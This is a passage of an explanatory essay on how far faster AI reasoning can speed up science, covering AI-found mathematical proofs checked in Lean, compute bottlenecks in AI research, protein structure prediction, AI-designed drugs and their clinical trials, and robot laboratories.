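Some of the jump probably won't be repeated, because a new method first solves the problems that suit it, and those that remain may well be harder. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, worries that good problems could become scarce. Tao (2026) compares them to drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Anyone can ask for a very distant digit of pi, but the answer would teach nobody anything. Someone has to find questions worth answering, and it is much less clear from these results whether AI can do that as fast as it finds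 answers.

### One proof: the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous problem to fall in 2026 concerns prime numbers, which can be divided only by themselves and one. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied them through the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

which mathematicians can extend to nearly all complex numbers *s*, including values for which the sum itself makes no sense. The function has the value zero at infinitely many points, and all except a well-understood set of these zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. Riemann's hypothesis is that their real part is always exactly ½.

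This matters because a smooth formula estimates how many primes lie below a number *x*, and each zero with real part *b* adds a ripple of size about *x*^*b* to the true count. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The formula's error there could be around 10²¹ if some zeros had real parts near 7/8, but it is only around 10¹² if all the real parts are ½.

OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Until then, nobody had excluded zeros from any strip of constant width. Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI model.

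Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, though the 7/8 theorem was an exception. Alpöge, by contrast, guided Claude repeatedly over months, according to coverage collected in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). In his own account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in a simpler area of mathematics, then moved to another where he hoped to combine two ideas, and he credits Claude with a key suggestion towards the end. It is hard to say how much credit each deserves. They certainly had a lot of earlier mathematics to build on, since the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

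No human could have checked Alpöge's proof by reading it, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Even at one month per 129 pages, a reader would need about 160 years to check Alpöge's.

He instead released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every step in a Lean proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does, so people can check a proof without understanding the argument or knowing who wrote it.

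They do need to know what the code proves. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions for claims of this kind:

1. Does the formal statement match the original problem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, completed these checks and certified the proof the next day. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the groups ran several separate proof-checking programs, so a single faulty program could not have let a mistake through.

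A smaller example shows what such an audit involves. In December 2026 Anthropic published Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, a question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. Mathematicians had known since the 1980s that counterexamples exist in a broader class of spaces, so if the formal statement had been written carelessly, the proof could have established only an old result. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced every definition back to Mathlib and confirmed that the theorem was about the right spaces. The auditors ran the proof through three checkers written in different programming languages. To test whether one of the checkers would reject a faulty proof, they also gave it a copy with a necessary axiom missing, and it rejected the copy.

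Machines have also made writing such proofs much faster. In 2024 Buzzard started a project to put Wiles's proof into Lean, and expected it to take years. Claude did it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Claude was checking a theorem that was already known, and it relied on Lean, which people had spent years developing.

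On the day Alpöge announced his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written by hand in ordinary mathematical prose. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Checking a proof, the mathematical equivalent of running an experiment, has therefore become fast as well. Understanding one still takes people much longer. Mathematicians expect to spend years extracting the ideas from Alpöge's code, though a superintelligence that only wanted to use the theorem would not have to wait for them.

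However, very little new technology depends on someone first proving a theorem. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some once people understand the new ideas. One result is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly to split signals into frequencies. The standard method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* numbers, and the new one replaces log *n* with (log *n*)^0.9999999999999. Even if *n* were the number of atoms in the observable universe, this would save less than a trillionth of the work.

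### Calculations in theoretical physics

Some calculations in physics also need only a computer once a physicist has chosen the theory, stated the assumptions and decided what to calculate. These are closer to the original question about energy and machines. One example is calculating the Shockley–Queisser limit for solar cells. Another is calculating Mercury's orbit from Einstein's draft theory, where a fast and reliable checker would have caught the error in the Sun's mass. Proposing that theory and testing it against observations are different kinds of work.

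### AI research runs on scarce computers

Research on AI is also digital. A researcher thinks of a better way to train a model, writes the code, trains a test model and looks at its score, without waiting for cells to grow or solar panels to age. But training takes a lot of computing power, or compute, and other researchers want the same machines. A mind that thought 10,000 times faster would soon have far more experiments planned than it had the compute to run.

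AI research also depends on heavy industry for its computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplied together, these increase the effective supply of compute about elevenfold a year. Without the better algorithms, it would grow nearly fourfold, and that growth requires better chips, more factories and more electricity.

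Better ideas can get more research out of the same computers. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). A laboratory with the same computers could therefore run 700 times as many experiments of that size. Chapin's team at Bell Labs had no comparable way to speed up a furnace. But AI researchers now want to improve much larger models than GPT-2, and the dispute about compute is largely about whether they can learn how to do so from small experiments.

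### Can thinking replace computers?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily research labour and compute can replace each other. It is roughly the percentage by which laboratories increase their compute per researcher when computers become 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The elasticity is high if the two are easy to swap, and zero if every researcher needs exactly one computer, because compute per researcher then stays the same whatever the price.

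A common formula turns this number into a prediction about research output. With thinking *T*, compute *C* and elasticity *e*,

output = [½*T*^*a* + ½*C*^*a*]^(1/*a*), where *a* = 1 − 1/*e*

Suppose *T* and *C* both start at 1, so output is also 1. The amount of thinking then becomes 10,000 times larger, while the computers stay the same.

| Elasticity | Research output |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 3,200 times as much |
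| 1 | 100 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 0 | no more than before |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking. A lower elasticity is worse, because thinking then can't make up for even half of the missing compute.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in a 2025 paper on compute bottlenecks, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their estimate was about 2.58, which would mean that more thinking could largely replace compute, but the other was close to zero, which would mean that it could hardly do so.

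The first version counts all the computing power available for research. The second divides that by the amount needed to train a leading model, which gives the number of full-scale experiments a laboratory could run. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to researchers' wages, and laboratories respond by using six times as much compute per researcher. By the first count, they have substituted a great deal of compute for labour. But if training a leading model also takes six times as much compute, the number of full-scale experiments per researcher stays the same, so the second count shows no substitution.

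The right count depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a trick that works in a small model also works in a large one, researchers can test it with little compute, and the first estimate is nearer the truth. If many tricks work only at full scale, or stop working there, the second estimate is nearer. Probably only some tricks carry over from small models to large ones. Both estimates also extrapolate far beyond the data, which come from only four companies, none of which has had 10,000 times as much research labour per computer.

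Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is too little, but they think this figure has been rising.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models two kinds of progress needed for AI research to keep accelerating itself. AI must become able to do more of the research tasks, and it must need less compute to run, because otherwise a fixed number of computers has to be spread over more and more automated tasks. Each kind of progress must more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. On a scale where anything above 1 is enough, Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability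 and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide margins of error. A self-sustaining acceleration followed in 49% of his simulations. His model leaves out the compute that experiments use, so a severe shortage of it would lower the odds.

### Agent workdays and task lengths

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agent time for every human workday, according to company measurements reported by DeBardeleben. OpenAI also reports faster code contributions.

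Even if an agent's day were as good as a person's, adding 3.1 agent days to each human day would not make research four times faster. The formula above would give a speed-up of about 2.3 with the high elasticity and none with an elasticity of zero. Some agent work also replaces no human work, because researchers order extra analyses that they would never have spent a day on themselves. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter, but DeBardeleben notes that the company had more compute, which may explain part of the increase.

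Success on separate tasks is also a poor guide to success on whole projects. If a project needs five tasks in a row and agents succeed at each half the time, they will finish it unaided only about 3% of the time, assuming that failures are independent. People can step in when a task fails, and the project may still finish much sooner than without agents. Its pace then depends on how quickly people notice and fix the failures.

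METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. According to Tadepalli, this time horizon has doubled every four to seven months on a set of software and research tasks. Tadepalli used the trend to estimate how fast AI is becoming able to do more of the research.

Even if the time horizon grew faster, a self-sustaining acceleration might not become much more likely, because efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of his simulations. A time horizon also doesn't measure how long the work takes. A model may be able to do a week's worth of planning, but if the plan requires a month of training on every available computer, the result still takes a month.

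### When a computer cannot do the check

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. That seems right for code, proofs and algorithms, where tests are easy to run and give clear results. Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious, even about AI research, because systems could become much better at raising scores on research benchmarks without becoming equally useful elsewhere.

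OpenAI's 4,000 problems show why it matters how much time and material a test takes. The model produced no listed result for about nine in ten of them, but this hardly mattered because a failed attempt used only some computing. Suppose an AI had 4,000 ideas for a more durable perovskite solar cell and one in ten was good. It would have to make 4,000 cells and bake each for about six weeks. With enough ovens it could test them all at once, but it would still have to wait six weeks before using the results to begin a second round, whereas a mathematical AI can go through many rounds in an afternoon.

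Mathematics can also settle a question about an equation without settling the corresponding question about nature. In September 2026 OpenAI used up to 10,000 agents to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of flowing liquids, can break down in a finite time. Real water can't follow such a solution to the point of breakdown, because it consists of molecules and the equations treat it as continuous. To find out what it does instead, somebody would have to measure it or simulate its molecules using measured forces.

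## Proteins and medicines: what existing data can replace and what it cannot

Biologists can calculate very little from first principles, but they have spent decades measuring living things and storing the results in public databases. Those databases now hold enough data to answer some questions without new experiments.

In a 2008 essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly mocked a story in which a new AI solves "the protein folding problem for artificial proteins" in a few hours. Twelve years later, AI largely solved the problem for natural proteins.

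### Predicting a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The cell joins them in the order a gene specifies, and the chain then folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and found that it could regain its shape and function in a test tube. The order of the amino acids must therefore determine the shape, at least for many proteins. The folding problem is to predict the shape from the order.

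Checking every possible shape of a protein would take far too long. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. At ten trillion shapes a second, checking them all would take about 10²⁷ years, and a mind 10,000 times faster would still need about 10²³ years. Another method calculates the forces on every atom and moves the atoms forward in tiny time steps. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used it to simulate the folding of 12 small proteins on a purpose-built supercomputer. The largest had 80 amino acids, whereas a typical human protein has several hundred. The formulas for the forces also contained constants that people had fitted to measurements.

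DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 instead learned from recorded data. Given a protein, it first searches databases of gene sequences for relatives of that protein in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bulkier often survives only when another mutation makes its neighbour smaller. Positions that change together across species are therefore probably close together in space. AlphaFold 2 keeps one table of the related sequences and another of every pair of positions in the protein, and a neural network repeatedly uses each table to improve the other. Some steps compare three positions at once, because the distances between them must form a possible triangle. A last stage turns the tables into coordinates for the atoms, and the program then repeats the process, starting from its first answer.

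In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a competition in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. CASP's main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close to their measured positions, and the organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to an experimental result. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87 for the hardest proteins. Its typical error along the chain's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next-best team's error was nearly three times as large.

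### What AlphaFold 2 stood on

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists started in 1971 with seven structures. To determine one structure, researchers usually had to produce the protein, crystallize it and fire X-rays at it, which could take months or years. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, the training set cost about $17 billion.

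This supports Kelly's general point that science needs data as well as thought, since half a century of theory had not produced an accurate method without those measurements. But it also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's first way of reducing the number of tests needed, which is noticing that earlier observations already contain the answer. Nobody collected the structures to train an AI, and DeepMind did not need to measure additional ones.

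A better method might also have needed much less data. Researchers who rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as OpenFold found that training it on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, gave nearly the same accuracy. The Protein Data Bank reached roughly that size in the early 2000s, although gene databases were still small then and computers were much slower.

The "few hours" in Kelly's example are still unrealistic. DeepMind's team redesigned the system between the 2018 and 2020 competitions. At 10,000 times human speed, two years of thought would take less than two hours, but one full training run took about 11 days on the chips DeepMind used. The team had to try many designs, so a faster mind with the same computers would probably have needed weeks or months.

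David Baker's laboratory had designed an artificial protein with a shape unknown in nature by 2003, five years before Kelly's essay. Designing a protein can be easier than predicting the shape of a natural one, because the designer can choose a sequence that folds reliably. In 2023 the same laboratory tested designs from its program RFdiffusion that were meant to stick to target proteins, and about one in five did. If successes are independent, a batch of 20 has about a 99% chance of containing at least one that works. An AI could order the whole batch at once and wait for one set of results. But sticking to a target is a much simpler task than building a machine.

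### Searching DNA for new enzymes

Databases can also contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unfamiliar enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that researchers have turned into a tool for editing genes. The search took nearly 20,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as one person works in ten years.

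The discovery may not have been new. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considers it essentially the same as unpublished work his team there had discussed with Claude. He does not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people steered the search more than Anthropic's account suggests. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

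The dispute resembles the leakage problem in models trained only on old text, because the agents may have had access to the answer or a strong hint. Even without a hint, they depended on organisms that other people had collected and sequenced. The 21 hours cover only the search, and the research isn't finished. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, and finding out will probably take laboratory work.

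### From a target to a patient

Developing a medicine usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for a compound that changes what the target does, then improve the compound until it is worth testing in people. The candidate then goes through safety tests in animals, followed by three phases of human trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the American regulator's figures for how long each phase takes and how many drugs pass it.

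The table compares these figures with the history of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Rentosertib's maker, Insilico Medicine (2026), used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. Some of the dates come from *A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery*, on the anonymous website Rentosertib Tracker, and are less certain than the rest.

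| Stage | Usual time | Share that pass | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 2.5–4 years | – | About 18 months |
| Animal safety tests | About 1 year | – | About 1 year |
| Phase 1: is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 70% | From November 2021, 78 healthy people |
| Phase 2: does it seem to work? | Up to 2 years | 33% | July 2023 to June 2024, 71 patients |
| Phase 3: does it work in a large group? | 1–4 years | 25–30% | From September 2026, 320 patients |
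| Regulator's review | 6–10 months | – | Not yet |

Multiplying the pass rates shows that only about 6% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3.

### How AI designed rentosertib

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that ranked possible targets by combining measurements of gene activity in patients' lungs, maps of how proteins interact, and the scientific literature. To check the method, Insilico's researchers trained the program only on data from before a chosen date and tested whether it predicted targets that drug companies pursued later, much like the historical-cutoff models. Its first choice among one family of proteins was TNIK, which other researchers had connected with scarring but nobody had tried as a target in IPF.

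A second program generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK whose shape other scientists had already measured with X-rays. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. Some of the first molecules stuck to TNIK very well, but they dissolved poorly and preparations of human and mouse liver broke them down too fast, so the team had to revise them. Insilico Medicine says that its projects now typically need 60 to 200 molecules and 12 to 18 months to reach a candidate, which would be much faster than usual.

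### What 71 patients could show

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase 2a trial, a small, early test in patients. They took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly checked safety, and between 71% and 83% of patients in each group had at least one side effect or other medical problem. The rate was lowest in the placebo group, but the differences were small. The side effects that most often led patients to stop taking the drug were liver damage and diarrhoea.

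Xu and colleagues also measured how much air patients could breathe out after filling their lungs. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres on average, while the 17 on placebo lost 20. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a review article, puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 millilitres, so an effect of this size would be valuable if it is real.

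But the groups were small, and patients differ a lot. The published margins of error imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to 250 millilitres for the 119-millilitre difference, so the true effect could be zero or twice as large as measured. The highest dose also performed best of the three, which makes a lucky result more likely.

Another lung drug, ziritaxestat, shows why a longer trial was necessary. In a 12-week trial with 23 IPF patients, those taking it gained about 25 millilitres of lung capacity and those on placebo lost about 70, a difference almost as large as rentosertib's. But in two much larger trials that measured decline over 52 weeks, the drug did not slow it (Maher, 2023).

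Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will also last 52 weeks for each patient, and its main measure is the yearly decline in lung capacity, according to Respiratory Therapy. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose. If recruitment takes a year, treatment will end in late 2028, more than nine years after the project began. Designing the molecule took about a sixth of that time, so an AI that designed it instantly would have made the project only 1.2 times faster.

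### Other AI-designed drugs

By October 2026 no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full approval in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from the Japanese company Takeda. IntuitionLabs reports that it beat an approved rival in a phase 3 trial in June 2026, and that the American regulator should decide on it in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI discovery depends on the definition, because its designers relied largely on simulations of molecular physics, starting around 2016, and other researchers had already shown that its target matters in the disease. It is a good example for the dispute about reasoning either way, because calculation replaced some of the chemists' experiments.

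Other results are mixed. In a phase 2 trial, a drug from the American company Recursion reduced intestinal polyps by 43% to 53% in people with an inherited disease. The company dropped another drug, REC-994, in May 2025 despite an encouraging earlier trial, according to IntuitionLabs.

ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. Between 80% and 90% passed phase 1 clinical trials. The historical rate is about half according to ProMarket, and 70% according to the American regulator. In phase 2, about 40% succeeded, which is no better than usual. Only about ten molecules had reached phase 2, so the true success rate could easily be 20% or 70%.

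Still, we would expect this pattern if AI does best where data are plentiful. Chemists have tested huge numbers of compounds for toxicity and for how the body absorbs them, and a program can learn from those tests to avoid molecules likely to fail on either count. Phase 2 is often the first test of whether acting on a drug's target helps patients, and for a new target, no database contains the answer. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares phase 2 to a slow toll booth, where a faster car only joins the queue sooner.

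A superintelligence could test many drugs at once if there were enough patients for the trials. At the regulator's pass rates, it would need to start about 16 drugs to expect one success. If each trial were as large as rentosertib's, testing 16 IPF drugs side by side would take about 2,000 patients in phases 2 and 3. At the rate Ren and colleagues cite, the United States alone has over 20,000 new cases a year. So a high failure rate need not delay the first success much, though it would expose many patients to drugs that don't work.

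### Which delays could reasoning shorten?

Some of the waiting is biological, because scar tissue builds up over months and researchers can't see in a week whether a drug slows it. For rentosertib, treatment lasts 12 weeks in phase 2a and 52 weeks in phase 3, a total of 15 months. The trials as a whole will take about seven years, so this strictly biological wait is less than a fifth of the time.

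An early sign of success, such as a protein in the blood that changes within days, can shorten even this part. Better reasoning would help find such signs, but somebody has to confirm that they predict what happens to patients. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial of two of the drugs found that patients given one or the other were more than twice as likely to die as those on placebo.

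Other delays are statistical. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual standard of evidence, a trial needs about

patients per group = 16 × (spread / effect)²

where the spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. In rentosertib's phase 2a trial it was about 180 millilitres. Detecting an effect of 119 millilitres would take about 37 patients per group, twice as many as the trial had. An effect half as large would take about 150 per group, close to the size of the phase 3 trial. Finding and enrolling so many people takes time. Insilico's chief executive told GEN that the company ran phase 2a in China because the country has many IPF patients and hospitals there enrol them quickly.

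A better designer could help most by reducing the number of patients a trial needs. A trial needs a quarter as many patients if the drug works twice as well, or if the measurements have half the spread. Choosing patients whose disease depends on the drug's target would also make the effect larger. But all three require a better understanding of the disease, some of which has to come from new measurements.

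The remaining delays are regulatory and organisational. More than two years passed between the end of rentosertib's phase 2a trial and the first dose in phase 3. During that time Insilico had to analyse the results, plan the next trial and get permission for it. Faster thinking could shorten the analysis and the paperwork, but not the time human officials and investors take to decide. An AI that didn't need their permission could skip that wait, but it would still need the trial to learn whether the drug works.

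COVID-19 vaccines show how fast a project can go when almost everyone wants it to. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, because researchers had already learned from related viruses which protein to copy and how to keep it in the right shape. American regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use 11 months later. Nearly all of that time went into manufacturing and testing. The trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's rival vaccine had more than 43,000 participants, but researchers still had to wait until enough of them caught the disease. The final analysis used 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. Deliberately infecting volunteers could have given an answer sooner, but many people thought it unethical.

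### A century of biology in ten years

The best-known argument for a large but limited speed-up in biology is Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the benefit of adding a little more of one input. For example, an air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei asks how much each task would gain from more intelligence, and what would limit progress once intelligence was plentiful. For biology, he names the speed of experiments, the lack of clean data and the complexity of living things. He adds human rules and institutions as a further limit once trials begin.

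Amodei nevertheless thinks the returns are high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries are independent of one another, so an AI could work on them in parallel. He guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, which is the basis for his figure of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

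He also argues that many of these discoveries could have come years earlier. His example is CRISPR, which he says was known in the 1980s but not used to edit genes for another 25 years. This overstates the delay. The Japanese researchers who found the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 did not know what they were for. In 2005, others compared sequences on a computer and noticed that the pieces between the repeats matched DNA from viruses. An experiment with yoghurt bacteria confirmed in 2007 that CRISPR defends bacteria against viruses, and a gene-cutting tool followed in 2012. A faster reader might have made the connection to viruses as soon as the sequences were available, but most of them had not been determined in 1987.

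*The Novelty Bottleneck* gets the same tenfold limit from Amdahl's law by assuming, for illustration, that 90% of scientific work is routine and the other 10% consists of insights that have to come one after another. Reaching that limit also requires the routine work to take almost no time. If routine work went only ten times faster, which the paper calls plausible, the overall speed-up would be 5.3 and a century of scientific work would take 19 years.

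In this version of the argument, insight is the slow part, but it is also what a speed superintelligence would speed up most. *The Novelty Bottleneck* accepts that an AI thinking 100 times faster than a human could have a year's worth of successive insights in a few days. The slow part would then be the routine work done in a laboratory or a hospital. The paper's model leaves out clinical trials, which the paper treats as an additional delay.

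Amodei's own reasoning is different. He thinks that experiments take a certain time and that researchers must repeat them a certain number of times, because some facts can't be deduced. As a formula,

shortest possible time = rounds that must follow one another × time per round

Five successive one-year rounds take five years, however many projects an AI runs at once. This is why he can be open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, yet very sceptical of 100 years in one. If progress could speed up at most tenfold, as in the Amdahl version, 1,000 years of progress would take at least a century. For medicines, he expects each drug to take about a year from start to finish when the effect is large, and a few attempts to get it right.

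Amodei calls all of this a guess, and some people in the industry expect much less. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, for example, Dogum is highly doubtful that AI will cure most diseases within ten years. The drugs in trials today don't settle the disagreement, because people designed most of them with much weaker AI than Amodei has in mind.

### Did the Human Genome Project speed itself up?

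If time per round sets the limit, the obvious remedy is to shorten the rounds. In the online material for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares give the Human Genome Project as an example of people doing this. They write that people expected the project to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, that it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and that most of the mapping happened in the last two years.

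The Human Genome Project ran from October 1990 to April 2003 and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Its finished sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the methods of the time could not handle. Researchers did not complete the sequence until 2022.

The claim about the last two years seems to be wrong. The Human Genome Project's draft grew from about 10% of the genome to 90% in the roughly 15 months to mid-2000, almost three years before the project finished. After that, the laboratories mainly closed gaps and corrected errors. Besides clever thinking, the causes of the rapid growth included the laboratories' purchase of many new sequencing machines and the entry of a private competitor, Celera, in 1998.

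Finishing in 12.5 years instead of 15 is also only a 1.2-fold speed-up. Sequencing improved far more after the project ended, when engineers built machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. The cost of sequencing one human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 by the late 2010s, and the work now takes about a day. Engineers thinking at human speed made one kind of biological measurement thousands of times faster, but they needed more than a decade to develop the chemistry and the machines.

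## Materials and robot laboratories: making experiments faster

Sequencing machines sped up one kind of measurement, whereas robot laboratories are meant to speed up the whole research loop for things such as battery materials, catalysts and solar-cell films. Researchers call them self-driving or closed-loop laboratories, because software chooses each experiment, robots carry it out, and the result goes straight back to the software.

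*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) divides the cycle into four steps. The program first sets out what it knows, for instance by estimating how well each possible recipe will work and how uncertain each estimate is. It then picks the next experiment and translates it into instructions, which the machines carry out. The result changes the estimates, and the cycle starts again.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders this way. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes its three stations. The first weighs and mixes the ingredients. A robot arm then loads them into one of four furnaces, and another arm takes the cooled samples to be ground up and X-rayed. A program identifies the compounds in the powder from its X-ray pattern. If the intended compound makes up half the powder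 or less, another program suggests a new recipe.

### How many experiments a day?

Liu, Tang and colleagues collected several of the figures below in *Infrastructure First* (2026) and measured the last one themselves. The catalyst figure comes from *The convergent laboratory* (2026).

| System | Reported | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, a robot biologist | 2010 | Up to 1,000 experiments started per day |
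| Mobile robot chemist | 2020 | 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day |
| Robot that makes films for solar cells | 2020 | Up to 6,048 films a day |
| A-Lab | 2023 | 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day |
| Catalyst laboratory | 2026 | 30 catalysts tested in two hours |
| Robot arm that tests water | 2026 | 40–45 tests a day |

For comparison, Liu and colleagues say that a chemist working by hand rarely completes more than about ten organic reactions a day. The table's rows are hard to compare because making a film takes much less work than testing its quality.

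The water tests are the clearest comparison with a person, since the robot arm and a skilled operator do the same job. The operator manages 12 to 15 tests a day, and the arm does about three times as many. The arm moves at roughly human speed, though. A test takes nearly half an hour by hand, so about 48 would fit into 24 hours, and the arm's advantage is mostly that it works through the night. A mind 10,000 times faster could not get many more tests out of the same arm. It would need faster arms or more of them, and the hardware for this one costs about $10,000.

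### Fewer tests or fewer rounds

A laboratory can also need fewer experiments if it chooses them well. Suppose a film crystallises only above a certain temperature, which could lie anywhere in a range of 512 °C. Testing every degree takes 511 samples. Testing the middle of the range, discarding the wrong half and repeating takes only nine, because each test yields one bit of information and 2⁹ = 512.

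However, the nine tests have to follow one another. If each takes a day, the clever search takes nine days, while a laboratory with 511 furnaces could test every degree in one day. With seven furnaces, the best plan is to run seven evenly spaced tests at a time. Each round narrows the range to an eighth, so three rounds and 21 samples are enough. A superintelligence with plenty of furnaces and little time might therefore prefer to test every degree at once.

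Most real searches involve several variables and noisy results. *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design* (Gongora, Xu and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches on small 3D-printed structures, each made of two round platforms joined by twisted hollow columns. The aim was to find the toughest structure, the one that absorbs the most energy before it fails. The team could vary the number of columns and their twist, radius and wall thickness. Toughness is very hard to calculate because the columns buckle and press against each other. It also varied by about 13% among 240 copies of the same design.

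For the brute-force search, robots printed and crushed 600 designs spread evenly over the possibilities, three copies of each, which made 1,800 tests. For the adaptive search, a program used the results so far to estimate the toughness of every untested design, with a margin of error. During the first 12 hours it chose designs with the largest margins of error, where a test would teach it most. It then switched to a rule called expected improvement:

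expected improvement = average of max(0, toughness − best so far)

The program takes the average over all the values it predicts are possible for that design. A design scores well if its predicted toughness is high, or if the prediction is so uncertain that the design might be tough.

After 32 tests, the adaptive search had found a design as tough as the best from the brute-force search's 1,800 tests. After 64 tests, which took 24 hours, it had found a better one. At that pace, the brute-force search would have taken four weeks.

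A 56-fold saving is unusually large, partly because testing three copies of every design on an even grid is wasteful. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists later simulations of the same problem in which adaptive programs cut the number of tests only two- to eightfold compared with random choice. Across all the studies reviewed, the saving ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold, with a median of six. Random search needs about 69 tests for an even chance of hitting one of the best 1% of designs, so an adaptive search with the median saving would need about 12. The saving tends to be larger with more variables.

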